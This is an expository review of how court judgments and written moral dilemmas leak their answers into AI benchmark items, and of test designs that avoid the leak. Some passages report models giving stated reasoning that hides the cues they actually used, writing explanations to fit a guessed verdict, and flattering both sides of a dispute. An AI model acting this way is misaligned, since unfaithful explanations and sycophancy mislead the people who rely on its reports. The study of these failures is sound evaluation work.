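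Deciding which facts matter is part of legal reasoning. Lawyers have long disagreed about what makes a past case binding. Lord Halsbury held in 1907 that it was the judge's arguments, while Goodhart argued in 1930 that it was the facts together with the outcome. On Goodhart's view, a lawyer has to work out whether the new case resembles the old one in the facts that mattered. On Halsbury's view, the lawyer can take the reasoning from the old judgment, but still has to search a 400-page file for the events it applies to.

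*What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) tested the two views on Strasbourg cases. For a program that already had the facts of the new case, reading the arguments of the precedents cited in the judgment reduced uncertainty about the outcome by 10 percent, and reading the precedents' facts reduced it by 6 percent. This supports Halsbury's view overall, though the facts helped more for some articles, such as the right to life. The Court itself chose which precedents to cite, so both figures may include some leakage.

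The facts section of a judgment usually contains more than the reasoning uses, so a model still has to do some of the selecting. In *Tergek*, the case about printouts sent to a prisoner, paragraph 23 describes an earlier ruling by Turkey's Constitutional Court that checking photocopies as if they were books would overburden the prisons. The Strasbourg court relied heavily on that ruling when it found no violation. Given only a plain request, GPT-5.4 cited many other paragraphs but never mentioned paragraph 23, and it predicted a violation. It missed the legal point and also a hint, since a reader alert to hindsight drafting might have wondered why the Strasbourg court had quoted the ruling at such length.

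### Finding the facts as a separate task

Liu and colleagues responded to the problem by making fact-finding a separate task. One program takes the plaintiff's claims and the evidence from both sides and predicts the facts the judge will find. A second program uses the claims and these predicted facts to predict the ruling on each claim. In the experiments, the second program also received the evidence.

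Of 1,000 Chinese judgments retrieved from ten common types of case, such as lease disputes and inheritance, 657 described the evidence clearly enough to be kept. Always answering that the court granted the claim in full would be right for 39 percent of claims.

| Claims predicted correctly (%) | Evidence only | Evidence and predicted facts | Judge's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
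| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.1 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Chinese 8B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.2 |
| Average | 46.7 | 48.2 | 50.5 |

Liu and colleagues report that predicting the facts first closed 38.5 percent of the gap between evidence and findings. The average gap was only 3.7 points, so the gain was 1.4 points. Some of that gain may come simply from having the model write something out before it answers.

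The more useful result is that the order of evidence can change a model's prediction, a weakness that a test on settled facts would never reveal. Liu and colleagues varied this order in cases where both sides had submitted evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff in 18 percent of these cases when the defendant's evidence came last, but in only 2 percent when the plaintiff's evidence came last. The true share was 17 percent. GPT-4o's share of predicted losses hardly changed. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the order.

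Liu and colleagues, however, define the best fact-finding program as the one that leads to the most accurate rulings. A program could score well by guessing the winner and then writing facts to match, much as in hindsight drafting. They also compared the predicted facts with the judge's findings, but the judge had finished those findings knowing the result.

### Grading the reasons instead of the verdict

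If a correct verdict is weak evidence of legal reasoning, perhaps researchers should grade the reasons. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, reached a similar position by asking what a judge could learn from a program that predicts decisions. If the program was right in 80 percent of its test cases, that figure describes a group of cases, and the judge knows much more about the one to be decided. They compare it to an urn in which 80 percent of the balls are red and 20 percent are blue. The top ball is probably red, unless you know that the blue ones went in last. To find out whether the program is right about a particular case, the judge has to study the case, and then no longer needs the prediction.

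Bex and Prakken also point out that courts make mistakes: "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." They conclude that only a predictor's explanations could be useful to a judge. They thought programs working from the text of judgments could not provide such explanations, because a correlation between words and outcomes is not a legal reason.

Bex and Prakken's argument in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* is about judges, but their point about mistakes applies to any benchmark whose labels are court rulings. Their claim about text-based programs is less true now that language models can write pages of legal reasoning on request. That makes it more important to have legal experts rate a program's explanations, which they argue is necessary because good test scores do not show that the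 explanations are legally sound and no answer key exists. Medvedeva and McBride ask for explanations that are grounded in law, concern future judgments and have passed a check for soundness. In 2023 they knew of no system that met all three conditions.

### The Article 10 study

Raina and colleagues came closer than most to what Bex and Prakken wanted. They gave GPT-5.4 the list of precedents, along with the facts and the section on national law from each published judgment, about 5,000 words per case. The expert's instructions set out the Court's four-step test for freedom of expression, which asks whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference had a basis in national law, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

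The three law students, supervised by an expert, read the facts, the Court's reasoning and two of the model's answers side by side. They marked which steps were present and rated each from 1 to 5 for how comprehensive it was compared with the Court's version, or 0 if it was missing.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Steps present | Comprehensiveness | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
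| Expert's method | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Method drawn from the Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

The model evidently did not need to be given the four steps. Its reasoning was weakest on the last step, where the Court weighs practical considerations such as the workload of prison staff. Answers with the right verdict averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness and those with the wrong verdict averaged 4.20, and the correlation between comprehensiveness and getting the verdict right was 0.08.

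Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. They may well be right, but the correlation between accuracy and the ratings could hardly have been large, because the model got only four or five cases wrong under each set of instructions and nearly all the ratings were close to the top of the scale. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, barely more than chance would produce with ratings so tightly clustered. Three language models that graded the same answers agreed with one another more than the students did, but their scores only weakly matched the students' average.

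As printed, the fourth step of the expert's instructions is backwards. It tells the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it wasn't. If GPT-5.4 received that version, it probably didn't follow it literally, because doing so would have reversed most verdicts at that step.

### Does grading the reasons escape the leak?

Grading reasons catches a model that gives the right verdict with no legal argument for it, but not one that picks up the verdict from the wording and then writes a good argument. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between a plausible explanation, which looks reasonable to a reader, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. The students could judge only plausibility. GPT-5.4 also averaged between 1,700 and 3,600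 tokens (words or word parts) per case of hidden reasoning, which OpenAI does not release.

Models can start from an answer and then write reasons to fit it. *JPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to predict criminal judgments, used a "teacher" model that saw both the case and the real judgment. Without constraints, the teacher wrote its explanation to fit the judgment. A model that has guessed the answer from the phrase "failed to show" could do the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which language models used hidden cues to answer correctly but did not mention them in their stated reasoning.

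Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether the legal rule a model names affects its verdict. They kept the facts of 30 Strasbourg cases fixed and asked first about Article 8 (private and family life), then about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). The seven open-weight models usually named the right article, but their verdicts changed in only 31 to 59 percent of cases. Rewording the question alone changed 14 to 23 percent of verdicts in the five models tested for this.

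An unchanged verdict can be correct, because a state may have violated both articles or neither. In a parallel test on contracts, Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 12 items where the right answer differed between the two clauses. The verdicts should have changed every time, but changed in only 50 to 67 percent of cases. This result would be expected from a model that responds to the general drift of a text, but a model that misreads the rules would fail too. The samples are small, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

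The answer key can also reintroduce the leak. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 24,406 Korean judgments. Answers are marked out of ten, with half the points for the correct ruling and half for raising the issues that the court discussed and resolving them as it did. Lawyers who applied this key agreed closely, with an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

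A language model extracted both the answer key and the facts from the same judgment. It searched the whole text for facts, including the court's reasoning, because the facts section often leaves out details that prove important. In one insurance dispute, the court had to decide whether a death was an accident or the result of an existing condition. If the case description mentions that the deceased had previously fainted after drinking, a model being tested can tell that the existing condition was an issue. It then earns points for an issue that a lawyer with the raw file would have had to spot unaided. Close agreement between graders doesn't solve this problem, because they all use the same key.

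A better check is to change a fact and see whether the model's verdict changes accordingly. For *JPO*, lawyers edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 test cases so that the outcome should change. The model adjusted its answer correctly in 43 percent of cases before training and 83 percent after. Any hints left by the original court still point to the old answer, so a model that relies on them should fail. But drug quantities are an easy case, because the law often sets numerical thresholds. Experiments that randomise the facts apply the same idea more thoroughly.

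### Which claims a judgment-based score can support

| Claim about a model | What a high score on judgment texts shows |
|---|---|
| It can sort published judgments by outcome | This is what the score measures |
| It sorts them better than another model | Supported for that set of texts, but the ranking may change once the cues are gone |
| It can apply the law to settled facts | Weak support, unless the score clearly exceeds what the traces alone would give or the verdicts follow edited facts |
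| It can work out which facts matter | Little support, because the court has done most of the selecting |
| It can find the facts from conflicting evidence | No support |
| It can forecast decisions | No support |

Low scores can be more informative than high ones. Leakage normally makes a test easier, so a model that does badly even with the court's selection of facts is probably weak at applying the law. This assumes that the text contains what the judges relied on and that the label is correct. In *Tergek*, nothing in the model's input showed that the parties agreed on the legal basis, so a mistake on that step is weak evidence about its grasp of the law. Overlooking paragraph 23 is stronger evidence, because that paragraph was in the input.

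## Moral and professional-ethics benchmarks

Tests of moral judgment have no court rulings to use as labels, so their builders get labels in other ways. How much a text can reveal about its label depends largely on which came first.

| How builders get an item | What comes first | Signs of the answer in the text |
|---|---|---|
| A paid writer invents a story to fit a given answer | The answer | Measured |
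| Someone describes their own quarrel and a crowd votes on it | The text, unless its author edits it after the vote | Suspected in edited posts |
| A board rules on a case and publishes an account of it | The ruling | Suspected |

### Stories written to fit an answer

ETHICS is a collection of more than 130,000 items about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. To collect the short everyday items, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, 2020) asked crowd workers to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. The workers could invent facts to fit each label, whereas a judge who writes up the facts after ruling is at least bound by a record.

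Hendrycks and colleagues took several precautions. They had five other workers relabel each short item and kept it only if at least four agreed. They also required the two scenarios in a pair to be worded alike, so that most words appear under both labels. In a pair from the section on virtues, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. Neither version contains a word of praise or blame. In another pair, a customer who got too much change either "knowingly left" or "instantly returned it", and the adverbs convey some of the moral judgement.

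As a last precaution, Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the items by difficulty. They trained two small language models on four fifths of the items, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times with different splits. The items on which the models performed worst became the "Hard Test".

| Everyday morality, accuracy (%) | Ordinary test | Hard Test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
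| Averaging word meanings, ignoring order | 62.9 | 44.0 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3, shown a few solved examples | 73.3 | 66.0 |

The difference between the columns does not measure leakage alone, because the filter removes easy items whether or not leakage is what makes them easy. The two filtering models were compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so the filter also selects items that related models get wrong. GPT-3, which was not used in the filtering, lost only 7 points, while RoBERTa-large lost 27. RoBERTa may have learned giveaways during training that GPT-3 had no chance to learn, or the filter may simply have selected against models like RoBERTa. The word-averaging program's score is more informative because it was 13 points better than guessing on the ordinary test, which shows that word choice alone gives away part of the answer.

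Replacing a single word could also change a model's verdict. BERT-base gave a 37 percent chance that a narrator was clearly in the wrong when the narrator "advised" a woman to get sterilised "to improve the gene pool", and a 63 percent chance when the narrator "commanded" it. Some of that change is reasonable, because commanding this is worse than advising it. But changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the figure from 55 to 46 percent, although her name is morally irrelevant.

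Other shortcuts in ETHICS have little to do with wording. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 items from each of three sections. They found that 18 percent of the items on duties could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible. They also disagreed with the recorded answer on 19 percent of the well-being pairs.

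### When the story includes its ending

For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) gave writers a rule of conduct and asked for a story with two branches. The character follows the rule in one branch and breaks it in the other, and each branch ends with a consequence. In one story, the rule is to keep pets on a leash. When James follows it, he walks his border collie for an hour and she flops on the floor, exhausted. When he lets her off the leash, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

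The writers had instructions to avoid morally charged words such as "assaulted" or "steal" when describing the actions. To check how well this had worked, Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa to tell moral from immoral actions and tested it on three sets of stories. One had unfamiliar rules, one had actions described without the 100 words most tied to either label, and one had pairs of actions with very similar wording. Guessing would score 0.50.

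| Accuracy, by what the model reads | Unfamiliar rules | No telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Action and rule | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Action, rule, situation and aim | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Without the telltale words, accuracy on the action alone fell by five points. This is a rough estimate of the words' effect, because the stories in the sets also differ in other ways. The remaining accuracy of 0.79 isn't necessarily due to leakage. Most people know that dogs belong on a leash in public, and a model can judge such an action correctly without being given the rule.

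The consequence gave away much more. Models that read only the action and its consequence, without the rule or the situation, were 98 to 99 percent accurate. Emelin and colleagues explain that the writers gave good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones, so a model could answer by judging the mood of the last sentence. They add that actions mostly turn out this way in real life. That may be true, but James was already wrong when he unleashed the dog, before she jumped on anyone, and a model that relies on the pedestrian's anger to judge him has not applied the rule. This is the clearest measured giveaway in the moral datasets discussed here, and a builder can remove it by cutting the sentence that states the consequence.

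### A dilemma without its loaded words

Loaded words are harder to cut than endings, because many of them also carry facts. Here is an invented item with the label "wrong":

> While my neighbour was in hospital, I **sneaked** into her flat with the spare key and **snooped** through her post. When she came home, I **lied** to her about it.

And here it is in plainer words:

> While my neighbour was in hospital, I went into her flat with the spare key and looked through her post. When she came home, I told her I had not been in.

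| Loaded word | Replacement | What the reader no longer knows |
|---|---|---|
| sneaked | went | Whether the narrator was allowed in |
| snooped | looked | Whether she had asked for this, and what the narrator was after |
| lied | told her I had not been in | Nothing, since the false statement is still there |

The rewritten version still includes the lie, which counts against the narrator. The rest is unclear without "sneaked" and "snooped", because the writer used those words instead of giving the facts. If the neighbour had asked the narrator to look out for a letter from her insurer, going in was a favour and only the denial needs explaining. If the narrator wanted to find out how much money the neighbour had, the original label is still correct.

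Knowing that snooping is wrong is moral knowledge, but of a kind that a dictionary could supply. The plain version needs two missing facts: she had given the narrator the key for emergencies only, and the narrator wanted to see her bank statements. With those facts, a reader can reach the verdict without being told it. Replacing only the loaded words would have produced an item with too little context, a fault that Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin already found in 17 percent of the well-being items and 8 percent of those on duties.

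Sometimes two items differ only in the loaded word. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a pair in which the narrator either "exposed" or "covered up" the truth about something, so masking the verb would also remove the act being judged.

### A narrator and a crowd

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict they were part of, and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected about 32,000 of these stories, with 625,000 votes, for *Scruples*. They avoided paid writers partly because such writers leave giveaways in their text.

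The narrators have an obvious interest in the verdict, and their accounts are often slanted. The slant is not outcome leakage, because the voters decided on the basis of the same account and a model that reads it has no unfair advantage. But it does mean that the label records what readers thought of one side's story, as if a court had ruled on the application form without hearing the government.

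A pair of posts in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) shows how much an account of a conflict depends on who tells it. A teenager is angry at a mother for "leaving to get drinks at a sports bar" without making dinner, while the mother writes that she went out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A model that tells each narrator they are not at fault contradicts itself. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that a chatbot persona designed to be highly sycophantic sided with both narrators in 63 percent of 1,591 such pairs.

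**Edits after the vote** can leak the outcome. A narrator who has lost may add "Edit: OK, I get it, I've apologised to her." To avoid this, Lourie and colleagues recovered the original text from a bot that copies each post into the comments, and dropped posts for which they found no copy. Hendrycks and colleagues, who took the longer everyday items in ETHICS from the same forum, kept edited posts out of both test sets. The leak is plausible and easy to prevent, but neither team reports how much the edits would have given away.

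*Scruples* leaves out **deleted posts**, as most such datasets must, and this creates a case-selection problem. Suppose readers blame the narrator in 40 of 100 posts, and half of the blamed narrators delete their posts but only a tenth of the others do. The share of blamed narrators then falls from 40 to 27 percent. If the blamed delete mainly their most embarrassing stories, certain subjects will also correlate with innocence in the remaining posts. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

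In a sample from *Scruples*, 54 percent of the votes blamed the other person, 30 percent blamed the narrator and 9 percent blamed nobody, so a model that always sides with the narrator would agree with about 63 percent of the votes. Hendrycks and colleagues balanced their labels but kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement. This filter removes the disputed cases, where moral judgment is hardest.

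Lourie and colleagues looked for giveaways in the original posts. A program using only stylistic features, such as punctuation, had a macro-F1 of 0.162, almost the same as one that did not use the text (0.161). The best word-counting program reached 0.229, the best language model 0.305, and people 0.490. This is reassuring, but a current model might find clues that these programs missed.

Word choice mattered more when Lourie and colleagues cut each story down to a phrase, such as "putting parsley on my roommates scrambled eggs", and asked crowd workers which of two actions was less ethical. Actions described with "ruining" were judged less ethical 92 times out of 110, and those with "ordering" only 3 times out of 34. The workers judged the same phrases that the models read, so this isn't leakage either. But the phrases came from the narrators' own titles, and a narrator who writes "ruining"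 has already partly admitted fault.

### How much of the verdict is in the telling?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether rewriting a post changes a model's moral verdict on it. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 2,939 posts from early 2025 in 11 ways and collected verdicts from four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in a post, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts, about the same share that changed when the models were asked the same question again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3 percent.

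Part of that larger figure may come from changes to the question rather than the story. The first-person rewrite, for example, removed the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?". In a separate experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the posts the same and changed only the instructions. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 23 percent of the verdicts changed, and when they let the model answer freely, 55 percent changed. The models tested are also well behind current ones, whose verdicts may change less.

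The models tended to blame narrators more when they defended themselves. One man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when his account ended with a question. When it ended instead with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", with the events unchanged, three of the four switched to blaming him. However, how people talk about what they did can be evidence about them, and a human reader might have reacted in the same way.

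Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared eight models with the crowd on 4,000 posts, half of which had a top comment blaming the narrator. On average, the models cleared the narrator in 42 percent of that half. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as flattery. Much of it probably is, but the label is a single popular comment, so some of the 42 percent could be honest disagreement with it.

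### Boards that publish their own cases

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has had a Board of Ethical Review since 1954. The seven-member board gives opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations, and has issued more than 650 by NSPE's count. A typical opinion is structured like a short judgment, with facts, questions, discussion and conclusions, so a script could turn it into a test item just as easily.

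In NSPE's *Public Criticism*, Engineer A tells an audience that engineers in a newer discipline are "paid not to think". Engineer B, who works in that discipline, raises his hand and "tries to take the edge off" the remarks. He then writes a critical letter to A and sends copies to many leaders of the profession. The board found A's remarks unethical and B's letter ethical.

The phrase about taking the edge off gives B a kind motive before the reader reaches the question about his conduct. "Responds to the remarks" would have left his motive open. The wording looks like hindsight drafting, but this is only a suspicion because the opinion does not show who chose it. If the person who submitted the case wrote the phrase, it was in the record before the board decided. Checking this would require the original submissions, and no published study seems to have compared them with the opinions.

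Omissions could matter even more. In an opinion about engineers on a state registration board, NSPE's reviewers relied on "the facts submitted to us" and assumed honest conviction unless a fact suggested otherwise. Under that rule, leaving a damaging fact out of the published account changes which answer is correct.

The board approved B's letter only if it was consistent with what people had said at the meeting, and the facts don't show whether it was. A plain "ethical" label omits that condition. Labels can also become outdated. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed.

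SIROCCO, the best-known program built on professional ethics cases, retrieves the principles and past cases that bear on a new case, and it outperformed a program that searched the full text (McLaren, 2003, *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*). Because SIROCCO doesn't predict the verdict, facts slanted toward the verdict can't directly inflate that result. But McLaren writes that experts link principles to facts when they "rationalize their conclusions". If the ethics board mentions mainly the facts that its chosen principles call for, those principles become easier to retrieve, though nobody has measured this effect.

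Content moderation involves texts written before a decision and texts written after it. *The Gray Area* (2026) tests models on 24,000 decisions by Reddit moderators. The model judges the comment itself, which was written before any moderator saw it. An opinion from Facebook's Oversight Board, by contrast, is written after the decision. Nobody seems to have built a benchmark from these opinions, and labelling them would be awkward because a ruling can be mixed. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), for example, the board upheld the ban on Donald Trump but called its indefinite length inappropriate.

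Such a test would also have the same selection problem as appeal courts. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cites European Commission figures showing that platforms reversed about 30 percent of the moderation decisions that users contested with them, while outside dispute bodies overturned 52 percent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

### What newer benchmarks do about wording

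Many researchers still use the old items but make weaker claims about them. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 2,000 items from ETHICS to test whether social pressure moves a model towards or away from the recorded answer, and explicitly does not treat those answers as objective moral truth. Giveaway words matter less here because the study compares a model with itself, though they may make some answers harder to shift.

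Other studies vary the wording on purpose. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) puts unrelated text or pictures before the dilemma, and *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tests whether a model's position stays the same when the question switches between positive and negative phrasing. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) has a model retell Reddit posts in the third person, instructed to "keep every material fact". This removes the narrator's voice, but the rewriting model has to decide which facts are material, much as summarisers of court cases do.

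Research on models' internals also provides some evidence. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gave 14 models pairs of unfinished sentences, some about morality, some about other norms and some descriptive. When the sentences ended in "is morally", the models separated the two versions of a moral pair much more sharply than those of a descriptive pair (median gaps of 1.00 and 0.37). Without the word "morally", the gaps were 0.71 and 0.64. The internal features that seemed to represent morality mostly tracked the word "morally". The experiment could not rule out that the word simply suits moral sentences better.

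Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) think the main problem is that short dilemmas are too tidy. Their paper, *Discerning What Matters*, scored models on whether they identified the morally relevant features, weighed them sensibly and noticed missing information. On standard short dilemmas, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics. The researchers suspect that such tests greatly overestimate models' abilities, because the writer has already removed everything irrelevant. The same objection applies to a judge's statement of facts, and it holds even if the text contains no loaded words.

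*TenetBench* (2026) draws its items from the clauses of Russian professional codes instead of decided cases, so no board's account can influence their wording. It asks models to help breach a clause and compares their responses with those to a legitimate version of the same request. The builders still know which request is improper when they write it, so their wording could give this away. The models largely agreed on which requests were improper but differed in how many they refused. The benchmark therefore mostly measures willingness to refuse, which giveaway wording affects less than it would affect the results of a test of judgment.

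### Where the comparison with courts fails

Anyone can check a forecast of a court's ruling once the judgment is out, but no later event will show whether the teenager or the mother was in the wrong. The closest equivalent is the forum's vote. Predicting that vote from the original post is forecasting, with less outcome leakage than most court prediction, but it forecasts only the opinion of one forum's users. Lourie and colleagues describe their aim as predicting a community's judgments. They estimate that even a perfect forecaster would reach a macro-F1 of only about 0.71, because the community often splits.

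Labels can change when different people assign them. When workers in India relabeled the short everyday items for Hendrycks and colleagues, their labels matched the American ones 93.9 percent of the time, and the team suspected that idioms caused many of the mismatches. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) reports that even the best of 14 models agreed with the human majority on only 59 percent of trolley-style dilemmas, and treats the remaining disagreement as room for improvement. But unlike a program that gets the winner of a court case wrong, a model that disagrees with the majority on these dilemmas has not necessarily made a mistake.

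The formula for leakage is also hard to apply to invented stories because, unlike a communicated case, a story made up to fit an answer has no earlier document that a builder can go back to. However, moral items can be judged again after they are rewritten. A court won't rehear a case because someone has reworded the facts, but a builder who rewrites the story about the neighbour's post can show the new version to fresh readers and record what they think of it.

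## Building tests whose texts do not contain the answer

Builders of court-based tests can keep the answer out of the text by finding a document written before the decision, waiting for a ruling that nobody knows yet, or writing a new text without knowing the result. Each of the designs below solves part of the problem.

| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
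| Documents from before the decision | Hindsight drafting and editing | The text gives one side's story, and a language model may remember the ruling | Finding the documents |
| Pending cases | The same, plus memorised rulings | Settled and slow cases drop out | Months or years of waiting |
| Blind rewriting | Wording chosen to fit the result | Facts missing from the source stay missing | Several trained people per item |
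| Minimal pairs | Credit for clues that both versions share | The changed fact may clash with the rest of the text | Lawyers to check every change |
| Randomised facts | Any link between the varied facts and a real result | No court has ruled on the new version, so someone has to choose the right answer | A full case file for each legal question |

### Documents from before the decision

The right document for a test depends on who would use the forecast. Medvedeva and McBride point out that someone thinking of applying to Strasbourg has only their own account and the national rulings, usually in the national language. A law firm has its written submissions. The communicated case comes too late to inform the decision to apply, but it may help an applicant decide whether to settle.

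JURI SAYS, the forecasting website mentioned earlier, works from communicated cases. Every month, Medvedeva and colleagues' program downloads the Court's new documents, trains a model on everything except the latest month, and predicts the outcomes of that month's cases. In 2020 the database held 4,929 communicated cases with their results. The model also trained on facts sections from judgments in other cases, but this did not leak the answers because it made its predictions only from the communicated cases, which were written before judgment.

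Its accuracy was 75 percent, compared with the 65 to 68 percent that the group reported a year later on a smaller dataset. The paper gives no majority baseline, so it is hard to say how good 75 percent was. On the website of Medvedeva and colleagues, accuracy varied a lot from month to month. The site showed each prediction only after the judgment was out, so outsiders had to trust that the model had made it without access to the result.

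*ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) uses complaints, the documents that open a US lawsuit. Its roughly 10,800 complaints come from class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of a large group. The best models predicted the outcome correctly 63 percent of the time from the plaintiff's facts and allegations together, and 66 percent of the time from the allegations alone. Always answering "loss" would have been right about 51 percent of the time.

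Legal experts and final-year law students read 200 of these complaints and predicted the outcome correctly 53 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing for a sample of that size. Semo and colleagues contrast this with an Indian study in which five legal experts read the court's own summary of the facts and its reasoning, and matched the judges in 94 percent of cases. The courts and cases differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the Indian experts having read what the judges wrote.

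The labels in the class-action dataset are a bigger problem than the one-sided text. Semo and colleagues counted every settlement as a win and every uncontested dismissal as a loss, and these two groups make up 91 percent of the cases. Courts dismissed only 7 percent of the cases at the defendant's request. But a settlement can be tiny, and a plaintiff may drop a lawsuit after a private deal. The models therefore learned mainly which lawsuits end in a recorded settlement. Some areas of law were also strongly associated with one label, so recognising a claim for unpaid overtime, for example, might help a model predict the label without assessing the claim's merits.

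Medvedeva and McBride give scores for several other sources. McConnell and colleagues used complaints, Tippett and colleagues used legal briefs, and a Brazilian team used lower-court rulings to forecast appeals.

| Text | Whose account it gives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Communicated cases (JURI SAYS) | The applicant's, condensed by Court staff | 75% accuracy |
| US class-action complaints | The plaintiff's | 63–66% accuracy |
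| Complaints (McConnell) | The plaintiff's | 61% accuracy |
| Legal briefs (Tippett) | Usually one party's | 0.48 correlation |
| Lower-court rulings (Brazil) | The lower court's | 0.37 correlation |

The last two scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On a balanced set with as many false positives as false negatives, they would correspond to accuracies of about 74 and 69 percent. The Brazilian result may not belong in the table, because Semo and colleagues describe its input as the entire case description.

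Karl Branting and colleagues studied predictions made from texts written by people without a lawyer. Medvedeva and McBride cite that work and Tippett's as evidence that how the facts are worded affects a program's performance. A layperson may leave out a crucial date or spend two pages on an irrelevant insult, so a low score on such texts partly measures how well the writer understood the case.

Some sources are more balanced and would be good starting points for a two-sided benchmark. Semo and colleagues mention a Chinese dataset of 70,500 lending cases that combines the plaintiff's complaint with records of the debate in court. The US Supreme Court publishes most of its case filings, including both parties' briefs, and Danish Supreme Court cases come with the lower courts' rulings.

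Even when a text does not contain the answer, a program can score well without legal reasoning. Among the genuine forecasting studies in Medvedeva and McBride's survey, the highest accuracy was 79 percent, achieved by a program that predicted asylum decisions using data on the weather and news trends.

### Pending cases

If the court has not yet ruled, the text cannot contain the ruling. The builder fixes a list of pending cases and the text for each, collects a probability from every model, publishes a digital fingerprint of the predictions so that nobody can alter them later, and waits for the rulings. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this approach the gold standard for forecasting in general.

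Testing on undecided cases is slow, especially at the European Court of Human Rights, where the judgment often comes years after the court communicates the case to the government. Benchmark builders can shorten the wait by choosing cases close to a ruling, such as those in which the US Supreme Court has already heard oral argument.

The cases that finish first may differ from the rest, so a builder who publishes results after a year and drops the undecided cases creates a new case-selection problem. It is better to keep the original list and report how many cases ended in a ruling, settled, or remain open.

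Results can also depend on a few legal questions that many cases share. Suppose 40 pending cases all turn on whether one new surveillance law is compatible with the Convention. A model that gives the law a 50 percent chance in each case will finish in the middle of the table, and one that gives it no chance will finish first or last. Paleka and colleagues warn that when many models compete, the winner may just have made a lucky bet. They suggest testing over several separate periods. For courts, limiting how many cases in the set depend on the same legal question would also help.

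### Questions written with hindsight

Most forecasting tests use events that have already happened, because their builders cannot wait for future events to resolve. The choice of question can then give away the answer, even if the question contains no text written after the event.

A question about whether something will happen by a certain date can reveal its answer if it is used in a test before that date, because only one answer can already be confirmed. "Will Queen Elizabeth II live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knew it was being tested in 2025 could work out that the answer was "no". "Will the Court rule on this application before 2030?" has the same flaw in a 2026 test, when only "yes" can be known. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10 percent in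 another.

Questions made from news reports have a different flaw, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is "yes".

To test how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions from the same dataset without giving it any news. Its accuracy was up to 80 percent on four-option questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On questions from two forecasting sites, which people had written before the events, its accuracy was only 55 and 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

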